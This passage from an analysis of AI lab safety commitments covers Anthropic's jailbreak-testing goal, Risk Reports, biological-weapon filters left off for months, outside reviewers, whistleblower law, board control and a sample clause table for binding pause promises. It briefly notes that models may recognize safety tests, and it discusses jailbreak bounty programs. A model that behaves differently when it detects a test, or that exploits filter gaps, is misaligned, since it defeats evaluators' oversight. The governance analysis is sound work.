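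One goal offers some support. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters by January 1, 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks through its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties run from April to September. The goal had a deadline and a clear comparison, and Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but the company also chose the goal and judged the result.

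Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. That would address the weakness in OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team, a pledge that had no yearly schedule. But Anthropic would lose the freedom to move those people when a more urgent problem appeared.

Published reports can embarrass a company into keeping its commitments, but only if they include bad news. Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, included some. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report.

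The episode shows both a strength and a weakness of Risk Reports. Under the RSP, each report must cover important departures from the safeguards described in earlier reports, and Anthropic disclosed this departure even though doing so damaged its claim to have kept its strongest protections. However, the first report came out while the filters were off. Reports every three to six months are too infrequent to catch a missing safeguard in time, so a lab also needs automatic alerts and someone responsible for them.

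Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is long and detailed. Its section on dangerous behavior by the models themselves sets out eight main claims, with ratings such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". It also lists ways the analysis could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review does not replace one by an independent reader.

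Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work may not have close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers see nearly everything, have 30 days to comment, and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. The main weakness is that Anthropic seldom has to use these reviewers. A separate outside check on the RSP happens every year, but it covers procedures, not whether the models are safe.

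Evaluators who work inside a company could notice problems sooner, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Giving evaluators this access would raise the chance of detection in the deterrence formula, but a company that grants it voluntarily can withdraw it.

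### Who can change the rule and who can object

The personal lens focuses on the people who can waive a promise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They also propose policy changes for the board to approve. Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, so it can announce a weaker rule and apply it the same day. A waiting period would give staff and critics time to object, but it would also keep a mistaken rule in force for longer.

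Employees who disagree with a safety decision need access to information and someone to report their concerns to. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, but until July 2026 it had promised to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. The change protects sensitive details but reduces the number of people who could spot a misleading omission. Employee complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, which OpenAI's old exit terms could do.

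SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. It prohibits developers from stopping covered employees from reporting activities that they reasonably believe endanger the public or break the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The company must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses the internal reporting channel, and must remind covered employees of their rights every year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Steptoe, another law firm, notes that whistleblowers can sue if the company retaliates.

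The law's most serious gap is in whom it covers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints about these late changes. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and resigned with a public warning, might not have qualified. The contractors who used Claude for 11 months without its biological filters would not have qualified, although they were well placed to notice that the filters were missing. Protecting everyone who works on a model would bring more mistaken complaints, which would take time to investigate.

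### Control of Anthropic and OpenAI

The strength of a company's internal rules depends on the people who can replace its managers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors and must approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The trustees also comment publicly at the end of the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's yearly account of progress toward its mission.

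Under the RSP, the board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but does not need its approval. If the directors weakened a promise against the trust's advice, the trust's main remedy would be to elect different directors.

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. Formally, this is a stronger check than a safety officer who answers to the chief executive. But the two boards had mostly the same members when the new structure began, so the directors would largely have been supervising themselves.

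In 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but lacked the support to make the decision last. A trust or a safety committee could have the same problem. Either would be stronger with its own staff, direct access to test results and a plan for explaining an unpopular decision to employees. None of the release decisions described earlier shows either body overruling a chief executive, so outsiders don't know whether either would.

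### Rigid and flexible promises

Rigid promises are attractive because executives' judgment is least trustworthy when a large profit depends on it. A fixed rule makes it harder for them to persuade themselves that a danger is acceptable. It also helps other people plan, since job candidates deciding whether to join and rivals deciding whether to hold back need to know what the company will do.

Karnofsky accepts part of this argument but thinks people underestimate the harm a bad rule can do. AI changes so quickly that a company may remain bound by a rule that no longer makes anyone safer. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and the public may come to see safety rules in general as foolish. He admits that giving companies the flexibility to do the right thing also lets them do nothing, and he relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports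 and shame those that do badly.

The record supports rigid rules for protections that a company knows how to build. Anthropic's firm rule about ASL-3 helped get the work done, but its firm rule about much harder protections did not last long enough to apply. The record also offers some support for flexibility, because Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026 though no rule required it to. However, nobody could have relied on that delay in advance, and Anthropic could have ended it just as freely.

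A lab can commit to strict procedures even when the science is unsettled. It may not know which test will be best in two years, but it can still promise to have an outsider run the test, to publish the result, and not to apply rule changes to a model already in testing. Such promises are unlikely to become harmful as the technology changes, and a lab that breaks them will find it hard to blame the science.

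### Rewriting a vague promise

A company could keep the commitment "We will pause if risks are unacceptable" without ever pausing, because it contains no test and lets the executives who want to release the model decide what "unacceptable" means. The version below uses illustrative numbers and covers only hacking. A lab would need similar rules for other dangers.

| New clause | Failure it prevents | Cost |
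|---|---|---|
| A model crosses the threshold if it breaks into three of ten well-defended test networks without human help. | Executives decide what is acceptable after seeing the result. | The test may miss other ways of attacking, and the lab must replace it as models improve. |
| If an outside tester cannot give a clear result within 30 days, we will treat the model as having crossed the threshold. | Work continues because nobody can prove danger. | Some harmless models will wait. |
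| Within two days, we will stop training the model and use it only to develop safeguards. | The company calls a later launch a pause but keeps training. | Chips sit idle and rivals may catch up. |
| We will resume when the tester has tried for 200 hours and failed to get past our safeguards. | The pause ends when it becomes inconvenient, or has no achievable end. | A better attacker may succeed later. |
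| We may resume earlier only if the tester confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and ours must stay stronger. | A careless rival makes the whole promise impossible to keep, or a rumor about one becomes an excuse. | The least careful company can still lower the standard. |
| A named executive will carry out this policy, with 5% of our computing power reserved for tests and repairs. | The safety team loses the work's budget to a product team. | Other teams have fewer chips, even in quiet months. |
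| Changes need the approval of the board and an independent trust, take effect 60 days after publication, and do not apply to models already in testing. | The company weakens the rule just before it applies. | The company cannot quickly correct a bad rule. |
| We will announce any pause within seven days, and any employee or contractor may report a breach to an outside director or a regulator without punishment. | Managers hide a breach, or the only witnesses are afraid to speak. | Investors may panic, and some reports will be wrong. |
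| We will pay $500 million to an independent safety fund if an arbitrator finds that we broke this promise. | Breaking the promise is cheaper than keeping it. | Lawyers will press for weaker wording everywhere else. |

If a breach has a one-in-four chance of being detected, the $500 million payment is an expected loss of $125 million, enough to deter the company that could gain $100 million from the breach. The tester and the protected witnesses should make detection more likely, so a smaller payment might be enough.

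Few labs would accept all nine clauses. A lab willing to accept only three should choose the threshold, the default for unclear results and the 60-day notice. These cost much less than a reserved budget or a $500 million penalty, and without them the lab could avoid the other six by deciding that the model was safe or by changing the rule without warning.
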